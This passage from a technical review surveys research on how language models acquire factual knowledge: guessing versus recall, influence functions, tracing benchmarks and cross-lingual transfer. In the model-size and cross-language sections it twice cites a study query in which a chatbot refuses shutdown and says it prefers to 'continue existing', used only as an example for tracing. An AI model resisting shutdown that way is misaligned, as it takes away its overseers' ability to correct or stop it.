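Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, estimated how often models are right about facts for which the corpus offers no obvious evidence. They trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia, and counted the sentences naming both the subject and the object of each fact in BEAR, the multiple-choice benchmark that Sindlinger and colleagues also used. They then fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after *x* such sentences:

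$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here α measures how quickly each model improves with more sentences, while *L*₀ and *x*₀ are the same for all eight models. The best fit had *L*₀ = 0 and *x*₀ = 0.88, which implies that the models would answer 12% of questions correctly when no sentence named both entities. On a larger version of the benchmark, the figure was 8%. Random guessing would be correct about 3% of the time on a question with 32 candidates, the average number.

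The 12% comes from the fitted curve, which does not match the data closely everywhere. For the larger Llama model, α was 0.12, so the curve predicts 62% accuracy at 1,024 sentences and less than 80% even at 100,000, but the model correctly answered 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 sentences. Besides educated guesses, Christoph and colleagues give other explanations for correct answers when the search found no sentences stating the fact. The models may have used related facts, or the search may have missed sentences that stated it.

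### Telling guesses from recall

Asking a model about invented people measures guessing directly, because the model cannot have learned facts about them. Saynova and colleagues did this to build separate sets of examples for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They took names from a name generator and checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata. They kept an answer only if it was among a model's top three for at least five phrasings of the question and a single cue could explain it. Given "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of", GPT-2 XL answered "Japan", apparently because of the name. Given "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of", it answered "Canada", which it also favoured when the prompt had a pronoun instead of a name.

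These examples also show that testing several phrasings can miss some guesses. An answer that changes whenever the wording changes is probably a weak guess, and Saynova and colleagues classified answers that appeared for only one phrasing as guesswork. But a surname stays the same in every phrasing, so a guess based on it can be as consistent as a memory. Researchers can detect such a guess with matched wrong answers if they have measured which answers the name makes more likely. This is one reason to distinguish hard candidates from random ones in the Persian experiments. Two-hop tests have to exclude similar shortcuts from the question to the final answer.

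As examples of recall, Saynova and colleagues selected correct, consistent answers about subjects with many Wikipedia page views, and used filters to remove any that cues in the name or prompt could explain. They then looked for differences between the categories inside the models using causal tracing, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the subject, restores the original state at one layer and word position, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In the recall examples, the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most. In the examples based on cues, no position stood out. For guesswork, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. A small classifier given these measurements identified the right category 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, since there were four categories, including ordinary text that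 stated no fact.

In this comparison, the recall examples are about well-known subjects and the cue examples are about invented ones, so some of the difference may come from how familiar the name is rather than how the model found the answer. Comparing a remembered fact and a guessed fact about the same person would separate these two effects.

Mixing the categories can still mislead researchers. When Saynova and colleagues combined the three kinds of factual answer in roughly equal parts, the results resembled those for recall, although only about a third of the examples were recall. They also examined 1,209 correct GPT-2 XL answers that earlier studies had treated as recalled facts, and found that 510 might have been based on name or prompt cues.

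### What tracing returns for a guess

In the Solen example, if the corpus has 200 pages, each giving the birthplace of a different person with that surname, 70 might be born in Tarvik and 70 in Ostrel. Mira Solen is not among them, so none of the pages states where she was born. If a model gives each town its share of these pages, Tarvik has a 35% probability of being her birthplace. Removing one Tarvik page lowers this to 69/199, or 34.7%. In general, with *n* pages and a share *p*, removing one supporting page lowers the probability by (1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1). This effect is small, but because the two towns are tied, it would be enough to put Ostrel first, even though the removed page contributed no more than the other 69.

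Real traces contain many documents of this kind. Chang and colleagues found that 62% of the passages TrackStar ranked in the top ten for each fact contained at least part of the answer's name. Passages that matched only part of a name were more common for rarer facts, as expected if the model was guessing from names. The passage about a different Alemayehu is one such partial match. The many single-entity sentences in the rankings of Sindlinger and colleagues also fit this explanation.

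Wrong answers are useful here because the corpus is less likely to state them. For 1,592 questions that the 8-billion-parameter model got wrong, Chang and colleagues traced its answers to passages in the corpus. For 28.5% of these questions, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because the benchmark had missed a valid alternative. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one highly ranked passage was a web notice that repeated "only available in English and All Languages" many times.

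If the model guessed, such a list correctly reports what influenced it, even though a benchmark that accepts only documents stating the fact would count the list as a failure. Elazar and colleagues add that guessing is reasonable when the training data lacks the fact, as when a model uses Enrico Fermi's Italian name to guess that he was born in Rome. But the same list can come from a failure of tracing. The model may have learned the fact early in training from a document that states it, after which that document's gradient became too small for the document to rank highly.

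Testing the model on an invented person with the same surname can help separate these cases. If the model also favours Tarvik for "Kesta Solen", and the same pages rank highest for her, those pages probably support a guess from the name. If it gives Tarvik a much higher probability for Mira than for invented Solens, something beyond the surname must account for the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a sentence's influence on a wrong object, but this would not remove the name cue, because the surname itself favours Tarvik over most other towns. Subtracting the sentence's influence on "Kesta Solen was born in Tarvik" would remove much more of the cue. Retraining without any of the pages about other Solens would test directly whether the model is guessing from the surname. If it is, its preference for Tarvik should weaken for both Kesta and Mira.

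## Facts learned from many different wordings

A large corpus may state a fact such as Mira Solen's birthplace in dozens of wordings. Experiments with invented facts show that this variety makes a fact easier for a model to recall but harder to trace to specific training documents.

### Why variety helps

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran the best-known early experiments, in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote six-sentence biographies of them, with details such as birth date, birth city and employer. They trained small GPT-2-style models on all the biographies, fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the models could reproduce the text but largely failed to answer the test questions. Larger models and longer training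 did not help. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies in different wordings, or when the sentences came in a different order each time.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at the person's name. When the model had been trained on varied texts, the classifiers could recover nearly everything from the name. When it had been trained on one fixed text, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. This is probably because the birth city in a fixed text always follows the same birth date, so the model can use the name and date together as a cue, but a question contains only the name. Rewording and shuffling change everything around the city except the name, so the name is the only reliable cue.

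Including varied biographies of only some people also raised accuracy for those who had just one. When questions about half of the people were added to the original training, a model could answer 86.6% of the questions about the rest, even when each person had only one biography.

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues released CATT, a benchmark that teaches invented facts to the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. One of its two tasks is a cleaner test of variety. The model learns 50 rules for sorting everyday objects. Each object has four yes-or-no properties, and one of them decides whether the object goes to a queue called Cedar or one called Birch. For example, luggage with a red strap goes to Birch whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Every document about a rule lists the same eight worked cases and then states the rule, but the title, the noun, the order of the cases and the wording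 of the rule vary. The test questions use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

The researchers kept the amount of training fixed, so text about each rule appeared about 200 times regardless of the number of documents. With one document repeated 200 times, the model answered 55% of the questions correctly, little better than chance, while with 50 documents repeated four times each, it answered 96% correctly.

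The advantage of varied wording looks smaller over a few exposures in ordinary pretraining. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented entities into the continued training of OLMo. They compared ten identical copies of a passage with ten paraphrases, and measured the probability of key phrases in the original sentences and in reworded ones. Identical copies raised the probability more at first, even in reworded sentences, but the model tended to forget them faster, and the probabilities ended at a similar level. For reworded sentences, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of forgetting was 0.24 after copies and 0.20 after paraphrases at the earliest checkpoint, but 0.21 for both at the latest checkpoint. These figures describe probabilities, so they do not show which model would answer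 more questions correctly.

### Learning that words go together

Paraphrasing does not always produce flexible knowledge. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue that a model can learn that two names tend to appear together without learning how they are related. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital city, and made each city famous for an animal. The Narrative training text stated every fact directly in ten different ways, while the Referencing text only implied the facts. In their illustration with real places, the Referencing text says that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. A reader can work out that the capital is Paris, but Paris appears with France no more often than London or Rome does.

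The researchers used two ratios to distinguish the kinds of learning. Write *h* for the subject, *r* for the relation, *t* for the right object and *t′* for a wrong one:

$$\text{comparison}=\frac{p(t\mid r,h)}{p(t'\mid r,h)},\qquad \text{negation}=\frac{p(t\mid r,h)}{p(t\mid \neg r,h)}$$

The comparison ratio shows whether the model prefers "Paris" to "London" after "The capital city of France is". The negation ratio compares the probability of "Paris" after that prompt with its probability after "The capital city of France is not". A model that has learned only which words go together should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1, because adding "not" leaves the names unchanged. The models trained on Narrative text showed this pattern despite the ten paraphrases. Those trained on Referencing text scored high on both ratios.

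The two texts also led to different results on questions. The table gives percent accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Question type | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Asking for the subject | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparing two cities' animals | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Animal of a country's capital | 38.8 | 92.5 |

Direct questions would therefore not have shown the difference. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, Referencing text gave 74.6% on questions that combine facts and direct statements gave 61.3%, but both gave about 98% on single facts.

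Zhang and colleagues also undid the effects of fine-tuning one layer at a time. After Narrative training, answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. When they reset the upper two-thirds of the layers and trained again on the same text, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%. This suggests that the quickly learned word pattern had reduced the loss so much that little was left to drive further learning.

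However, the two texts differ in more than how often names appear together. Referencing passages are longer, mention wrong candidates, and require the model to connect separate lines, and any of these differences could have helped. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning.

Word-based tracing has trouble with text that implies a fact. The passage about coloured cities is a stating document, but BM25 would score it about as highly for "The capital of France is London" as for "The capital of France is Paris", because it contains both city names.

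### How rewording affects influence

Grosse and colleagues tested whether a sentence keeps its influence on an answer when it is reworded. They used two invented facts so that the model could not have learned them before. The first query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", completed with "Zorald Pfaff". The second was "Gleem is composed of", completed with "hydrogenium and oxium". For each query, the researchers wrote possible training sentences and calculated their influence on the completion.

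Sentences that reworded the fact kept their estimated influence as long as the answer came after the description. Sentences that kept the answer's name but changed the meaning had less influence, so the estimate depended on more than the name. Sentences that left out the answer had close to zero influence, about the same as irrelevant sentences.

These scores are estimates because the researchers did not train a model on any of the sentences, and the experiment covers only two facts. Still, if rewordings of a fact have similar influence, a corpus with dozens of them should produce dozens of similar scores, with no single clear source.

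The researchers searched real training data, and the results fit this expectation. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of a passage would multiply the completion's probability by *e*, about 2.7. For the eight queries whose scores they plotted, no passage reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these completions from many passages.

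Even an exact match can have a low influence score. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the most influential passage quoted the line in full but scored only 0.009 for the 52-billion-parameter model. The model had probably learned the line so well that another copy could hardly raise the line's probability.

### Model size

The same 2023 study compared models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one query, a chatbot refused to be shut down and wrote that it would prefer to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the query but were mostly unrelated to its meaning. One was about Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a crew prepares to abandon a ship's computer. For an arithmetic problem about selling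 clips, the smallest model's influential passages included a legal text about clips on an elevator, while the largest model's included a worked calculation about numbers of friends.

Model size mattered less for simple facts than for these examples, which involve reasoning and conversation. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", even the smallest model's top passages often contained the information needed to complete it.

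Chang and colleagues measured the trend for facts with TrackStar, using models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. TrackStar ranked sentences that state a fact higher as the models grew and as each model trained for longer. Its mean reciprocal rank for the largest model was 36.5 out of 100, still well below BM25's 59.2. The researchers suggest that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. But they traced the right answer whether or not a model had produced it, and the smallest model completed only 16% of the benchmark's prompts correctly, compared with 32% for the largest. Some of the trend may therefore come from tracing facts that the smaller models had never learned.

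Other results also suggest that increasing model size does not solve every problem. In the OLMo insertion experiment, each exposure raised the probability of a new fact more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but later checkpoints learned no more from an exposure than earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on direct statements, it scored 42.5% on multiple choice, lower than the 8-billion-parameter version. They trained only a small set of added weights in the larger model, so the comparison is not exact. All these models are weak by late-2026 standards, and the pattern could differ in current ones.

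### Tracing a fact with up to fifty documents

CATT's other task tests how well attribution methods work when several documents state the same fact. The model learns 50 invented functions, each of which returns one fixed value for any whole number. Another language model wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. Every test query contains the phrase "the output of" and applies a function to a number, and neither the phrase nor the number appears in the documents. For a fact with *N* documents, recall is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top *N*. A random ranking would score 0.02 for every *N*.

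| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed less | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for every document. Each distractor was a single line, worded like the query, that gave the right value for a different function, such as "The output of g(12) is v". TRAK's recall fell to almost zero, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. On the sorting rules, which had no distractors, EK-FAC never exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because the names of the functions and properties are distinctive.

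The benchmark counts every distractor as an error, but some may have influenced the model's answer. A line that puts the right value after "The output of" could well make the model more likely to give that value in the query, much as repeating a language's name could make a model more likely to guess that language.

### Two effects of redundancy

Redundancy lowers these scores in two ways. First, each document has a smaller true effect. Suppose the loss on a question after training on *n* equally useful statements is 4/(1 + *n*). With one statement, removing it raises the loss by 2. With 50 statements, removing one raises the loss by about 0.0016, while removing all of them raises it by 3.92. This is a mild form of overdetermination. In CATT, each document also appeared less often in training as the number of documents grew, which should weaken its effect further.

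The second is that small effects are harder to estimate. Exact scores would rank 50 documents with tiny positive effects above unrelated documents with none, but errors in the estimates can easily be larger than the effects. The two versions of TRAK in the table score the same documents for the same trained models, so the true effects are identical, but recall at 50 documents is 0.07 with heavy compression and 0.51 with less.

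Part of the remaining error comes from the factor 1 − *p* in the gradient of the ordinary loss, which can be derived in a few steps. At each position, the model gives every possible token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and a token's probability is its exponentiated score divided by the sum over all tokens. For the actual next token *y*, the ordinary loss, called cross-entropy, is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

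Its derivative with respect to *z*ᵧ is *p*ᵧ − 1, and its derivative with respect to any other score is that token's probability. The other probabilities add up to 1 − *p*ᵧ, so every derivative approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the right token. The loss that Yu and colleagues used to avoid this is the negative log-odds:

$$L_{\mathrm{LO}}=-\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}=-z_y+\log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j}$$

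Here the derivative with respect to *z*ᵧ is always −1, and the others are *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵧ), which always add up to 1. Comparing the two sets of derivatives gives

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}=(1-p_y)\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{LO}}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for the model's weights contains the same factor, which is one minus the probability the model gave the correct token. If a model gives "Tarvik" a probability of 0.99 in a sentence about Solen, cross-entropy multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. An unpredictable adjective with a probability of 0.1 has its gradient multiplied by 0.9, even though it reveals nothing about her birthplace.

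Averaging over a document weakens the signal further. CATT's function documents have about 240 tokens, so five tokens that carry the fact make up only 2% of the average. Many methods can split a document's score into one score per token, which let the researchers average only the ten highest. They tested this change and the log-odds loss with a plain comparison of gradients, using 50 documents per fact plus distractors. Recall was 0.01 with the standard method, 0.30 with top-token averaging alone, 0.35 with the log-odds loss alone, and 1.00 with both. Of the six methods compared on all of CATT, the plain gradient comparison gained the most from the combination and TrackStar gained the least.

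The loss seems to matter more than the choice of tokens. Without distractors, changing the loss alone raised the plain method's recall from 0.11 to 1.00, while keeping only the top tokens raised it to 0.27. With distractors, much of the benefit of choosing tokens comes from removing a bias towards short texts. A distractor has only about 12 tokens, so averaging divides its score by a much smaller number. Summing the log-odds scores over all tokens, instead of averaging them, gave an average recall of 0.85.

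Redundancy still lowered EK-FAC's recall on the sorting rules after both changes. Recall was 0.87 with five documents per rule, 0.20 with 30, and 0.41 with 50. Fine-tuning had also lowered the models' accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 to 30 points, so these figures may not apply to ordinary pretraining.

CATT does not test the rankings by retraining, so even perfect recall would not show that any one document made a difference. Yu and colleagues did retrain a model, using the benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. Removing every example annotated as stating the 50 test facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the same number of examples selected by the modified EK-FAC lowered it by 46 points, although the selection included only 28% of the annotated examples. This second removal also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts with the same relations, so some of the removed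 examples had probably taught the model what kind of answer fits a relation.

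## Facts learned in one language and recalled in another

A model that answers a question in Persian may have learned the answer from Persian text, learned it from text in another language (cross-lingual transfer), or guessed it from cues such as a surname. If the answer came from an English page about Mira Solen, that page may share no words with the Persian question.

### Shared representations and shared scripts

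Transfer is possible only if some part of the model treats "Poland" and its Persian equivalent alike. Wang, Adel and colleagues looked for such a part in *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025). They studied LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English, and BLOOM, a smaller model trained on a more even mix of languages. They asked both models the same factual questions in several languages. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into the words the model would predict if it stopped there.

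In the middle layers, the states for the same question in two languages became very similar. They stayed similar for longer than the states for questions about different subjects, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, so the two languages seem to share the answer itself in these layers and not just the type of question. LLaMA 2 predicted mostly English words at this stage, even when the question was in Chinese, and switched to the language of the question only in its last few layers.

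That late switch can fail. When Wang and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 for the capital of Canada in Chinese, "Ottawa" appeared in its middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto". Answering a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another is called cross-lingual inconsistency. The English text may therefore have affected the model even when it answers wrongly in Chinese.

A common script offers a more direct route, because "Paris" is the same token in English and French. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much depends on shared tokens. They added 2,048 invented facts to the pretraining text of bilingual models, with each fact appearing 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted a line to the accuracy in language *A*:

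$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

Here *N* is the number of times a fact appeared in each language, and β_B/β_A is the value of an appearance in language *B* relative to one in *A*. For English and Arabic, this ratio, averaged over both directions, was 0.9% in a 360-million-parameter model and 5.9% in a 7-billion-parameter one. A thousand appearances in one language were worth about 9 in the other for the smaller model and 59 for the larger. These figures are rough because accuracy rises more slowly with each further appearance.

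Gaber and colleagues next trained models on two otherwise identical copies of English, each with its own set of tokens. Transfer between the copies was about zero at both model sizes. When matching tokens shared half of their internal vector, the ratio rose to 82.7%. Replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent, while keeping Arabic grammar and word order, raised the small model's ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%. Spelling Arabic words in Latin letters without translating them did not help. A shared alphabet therefore seems to help when it gives words with the same meaning the same tokens, as it often does for names.

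Similar internal representations are not enough for transfer. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) experimented with 1-billion-parameter models, giving the non-English language a larger share of the token vocabulary. This made the representations of that language in the early and middle layers more similar to those of English, and increased the number of neurons involved in recalling the same fact in both languages. But it hardly changed the benefit of adding English training text. With every vocabulary, French gained most from the added English, while Arabic and Chinese did slightly worse. The researchers measured this benefit by the loss on ordinary text, so recall of particular facts could behave differently.

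### Influence across languages

Grosse and colleagues found the first evidence that cross-lingual influence grows with model size. For each of two English queries, they took the ten most influential English passages and calculated how much those passages influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the query. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the 810-million-parameter model, but their influence grew gradually through models of 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

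Only one of the two queries was a simple fact, about water, while the other was the chatbot's refusal to be shut down. The researchers also chose the ten passages separately for each model, which may explain part of the trend. The smallest model's passages matched the shutdown query mainly through shared strings, which translation removes, so rewording the query in English might also have weakened their influence.

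Grosse and colleagues also did not check these scores by retraining. *How do languages influence each other?* (2023) did, for multilingual fine-tuning on a paraphrase-detection task. Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the model's confidence, and the effect began to level off after about 100 examples. However, classifying sentence pairs is a different task from recalling facts.

### Removing facts from Persian text

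Romina Oji and colleagues used deletion to measure transfer in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, published in September 2026. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some of the original training data so that the model would not lose its English ability. Persian is a hard case for transfer because it uses a different script from English and shares almost no vocabulary with it.

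Their set of facts, SIFT, has 500 triples covering 20 relations, with 386 about globally prominent subjects and 114 about subjects from the Persian-speaking world. For each fact, the model chose among five candidate objects, using sentences a native speaker wrote in Persian. Hard candidates were close alternatives, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. Random candidates came from other facts with the same relation.

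The researchers trained separate models on several versions of the Persian text. In one, they removed every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact. In another, they removed every sentence that named the subject. In a third, they replaced those sentences with neutral ones that kept the subject's name but gave no relevant information. As a control, they removed a similar amount of text at random while keeping every sentence that named a subject or an object. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns are for hard candidates. "Transfer" is Persian accuracy on facts the model answered correctly in English, and "non-transfer" is Persian accuracy on the rest.

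| Persian training text | Share removed | Hard candidates | Random candidates | Transfer | Non-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 0 | 46.6 | 61.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| No subject–object sentences | 0.61 | 40.0 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| No subject sentences | 8.50 | 32.4 | 42.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Neutral subject sentences | 8.09 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
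| Random removal | 7.79 | 47.2 | 61.4 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

Random removal did not lower accuracy on hard candidates, so the loss of text alone cannot explain the other results. Removing only the sentences that named both entities left much of the knowledge in place, as it did in the English experiments. Transfer from English is probably not the main reason. Of the facts the model got wrong in English, it still got 30.1% right in Persian, which suggests that it was learning from the remaining Persian text. Removing every sentence about the subjects lowered this figure to 24.4%, almost the same as for the English model.

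The version without subject sentences is therefore the best test of transfer. Its accuracy of 32.4% is 6.4 points above the English model's, or 32 more correct answers out of 500. The gap between its transfer and non-transfer scores is 15.5 points. If the model would also guess 24.4% of the facts it knows in English correctly, the formula for separating learning from guessing implies that about a fifth of those facts transferred.

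That assumption may overstate how much knowledge transfers between languages. A cue that helps the model choose the right answer in English may also help in Persian, so the facts it gets right in English may be easier to guess in Persian. Oji and colleagues reply that the English model shows only a small gap between the two scores. But that model had no training in Persian, so it may have been unable to use cues in Persian sentences.

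The choice of baseline matters too. The researchers define the effect they want to measure as a difference between two probabilities of a correct Persian answer:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{English facts}) - P(\text{correct}\mid \text{no English facts})$$

Both probabilities apply when Persian statements and surface cues are absent, but the experiments approximate only the first. For the second, the researchers' formal analysis uses 20%, the accuracy of a random choice among five candidates, and estimates an effect of 12.4 points. Using the English model's 26.0% instead roughly halves that estimate. A better baseline would be a model trained only on Persian text with the subject sentences removed. The researchers trained a Persian-only model on the complete text, and it scored 35.0%.

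Transfer may also fail for the simpler reason that the model doesn't recognise the subject's name in Persian script, since it has had no practice with the name once every sentence about the subject is removed. The neutral sentences restored the name, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. Oji and colleagues suggest that these sentences taught the model a shallow Persian representation of the subject, or that the repetition did harm. However, when they phrased the test as questions and answers, the model trained on neutral sentences did slightly better than the one trained without sentences about the subject, so the effect of knowing the name remains unclear.

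Surface cues account for some of the apparent transfer. A Persian name often helps to rule out random candidates. Without subject sentences, the transfer score was 49.9% with random candidates, ten points higher than with hard ones.

Transfer also varied with how often a subject appeared in the English text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 appearances, the transfer score was close to the English model's accuracy. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million appearances, it was 46% to 51%. Even for subjects with 1 million to 10 million appearances, the model trained on the complete Persian text did much better, at 82%. Frequent subjects are also more famous, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

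The Persian-related subjects had a median of 284 appearances in English, compared with 196,000 for the globally prominent subjects, although the two groups were about equally common in Persian. The transfer score was 25.0% for the Persian-related subjects and 41.5% for the others. But the model answered only about 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts correctly in English, when random choice would give about 23. The 25.0% is therefore six correct answers out of 24, and most of those 24 may have been guesses in English. Because the model had little English knowledge of these subjects to transfer, the score is almost no evidence of how easily such knowledge would transfer.

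### Evidence from other models

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a mostly English model whose training data is public. They counted the documents in each language that named both the subject and the object of each fact. By the last checkpoint, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation was already strong after about 125 billion tokens of training.

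The model also recalled some facts that appeared in few documents. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated correct from incorrect answers, then examined the correct answers below it. There were only 7 in English but 209 in Arabic and 384 in Catalan. The researchers attribute them mainly to transfer from English. The internal representations of these prompts were closer to those of their English versions than was the case for rare facts the model got wrong, and most of the learning happened early in training.

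These exceptions are weaker evidence than Oji and colleagues' deletions. The cut-off was 3,485 documents for Arabic and 2,506 for Catalan, so a fact below it could still have appeared in thousands of documents in the language of the question. Many of the exceptions were also easy to guess because they involved relations with few possible answers, such as a place's continent or a person's religion.

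Larger models transfer more facts between languages, but far from all of them. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) used 384 questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, and translated each question into the other 11. Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, answered just over 41% correctly in both the original language and the language of the test. When it was right in the original language, it was also right in the test language 65% of the time. Transfer was generally easier between languages with the same script, even between Indonesian and the European languages, which are unrelated to it. A fact without a Wikipedia article in a language may still have appeared elsewhere in the training text in that language, so these figures may include some direct learning.

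Goldman and colleagues also tested whether the models had trouble finding the knowledge or using it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for answering correctly in both languages rose from 34.5% to 47.4% when the prompt named the original language and the article's title, and to 94.3% when the prompt contained the relevant text in the original language. The model was therefore much better at using a text in another language than at recalling a fact it had learned in another language. However, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where's Waldo?* that when two documents conflict, models tend to follow the one in the question's language.

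*LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) avoided earlier exposure by using films, music and sports results from after the models' original training. The researchers then trained each model on documents in one language and asked multiple-choice questions in others. Six models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 57% to 75% of the questions correctly in the other languages, counting only questions they had answered correctly in the training language. Each question had four options, and the scores are not corrected for the 25% that random guessing would get right.

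### Growing influence and weak transfer

Greater influence in larger models is compatible with weak transfer because training text can make the right answer much more probable without making it the most probable. Suppose a model gives the right Persian answer a probability of 5% and a wrong one 30%. If training on English pages raises the right answer to 15%, the pages have a large influence because they triple its probability. But the wrong answer is still more probable, so an accuracy test shows no transfer.

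The models also differ greatly in size. Grosse and colleagues found almost no cross-lingual influence at 810 million parameters, which fits the weak transfer in Oji and colleagues' 572-million-parameter model. Gaber and colleagues' work with invented facts extends the controlled evidence to 7 billion parameters, still far below the 52-billion-parameter model in which Grosse and colleagues found the strongest cross-lingual influence.

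A model can transfer more facts between languages without transferring a larger share of the facts it knows. Goldman and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family answered more questions correctly in both the original language and another one, at almost every increase in size up to the largest model, which has about 72 billion parameters. But the share of correct answers that carried over to another language rose by only about 7 points beyond 14 billion parameters. The larger models gained mostly by knowing more facts in the original language.

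### Tracing an answer to another language

Word matching fails across languages because BM25 does not match a word with its translation. A Persian question about Solen and an English page about her share no words unless one of them includes a name or number in the other's script. Between English and French, BM25 can match "Paris" but not "London" with "Londres", so its ranking depends on which names are spelled the same in both languages. A search for "France" and "Paris" also returns pages in both languages, which made it hard for Liu and colleagues to count French statements separately.

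A tracer can find documents that state the fact by translating the question and answer into every major language of the corpus and searching for all the usual spellings of the names. To find influential documents, it must also score text in every language without first filtering for words shared with the question and answer. Grosse and colleagues mostly avoided such a filter because it is biased towards text with overlapping words.

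Gradients can connect words in different languages, but some parts of them do this better than others. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, separate two ways in which training on one token can affect another. For a token in the query or the document, let *g* be the list of derivatives of the ordinary loss with respect to the raw token scores, the same ones that shrink as the model becomes certain. Let *W* be the matrix that turns the model's final internal state into those scores. The two effects depend on

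$$g_q^{\top}g_z \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_q^{\top}WW^{\top}g_z$$

where *q* marks the query and *z* the document. The product on the left is large mainly when the query and the document involve the same tokens, so it is usually small for a Persian answer and an English page. The product on the right also compares different tokens through their rows in *W*. If the English and Persian words for "Poland" have similar rows, training on one can affect the other.

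Ren and colleagues tested these measures by using them to find Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish translations of English test questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the left-hand effect alone found 48.8% of the translations in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and adding the right-hand effect raised this to 62.5%. On a set of mathematics problems, the same addition raised the share from 44.5% to 60.0%. HyperINF, an influence-function method, did better on MMLU (69.4%) but worse on mathematics (37.0%). A plain comparison of embeddings found only 12.5% on MMLU and 8.5% on mathematics. The test counts a translation as correct whether or not training on it would change the answer, so it measures how well a method finds matching content more than how well it finds the source of an answer.

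Deleting statements from the training data can settle the question, but only if the deletions cover both languages, since the statements in either language may be enough on their own. A full test would retrain the model once without the English statements, once without the Persian statements, and once without either. Oji and colleagues could remove only the Persian statements because they started from a model that had already learned from the English text.

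Even a complete search for statements of the fact could miss a document that mattered. A page that gives Solen's name in both scripts, but not her birthplace, might let a model recall in Persian what it learned about her in English.

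## Reversed relations and the reversal curse

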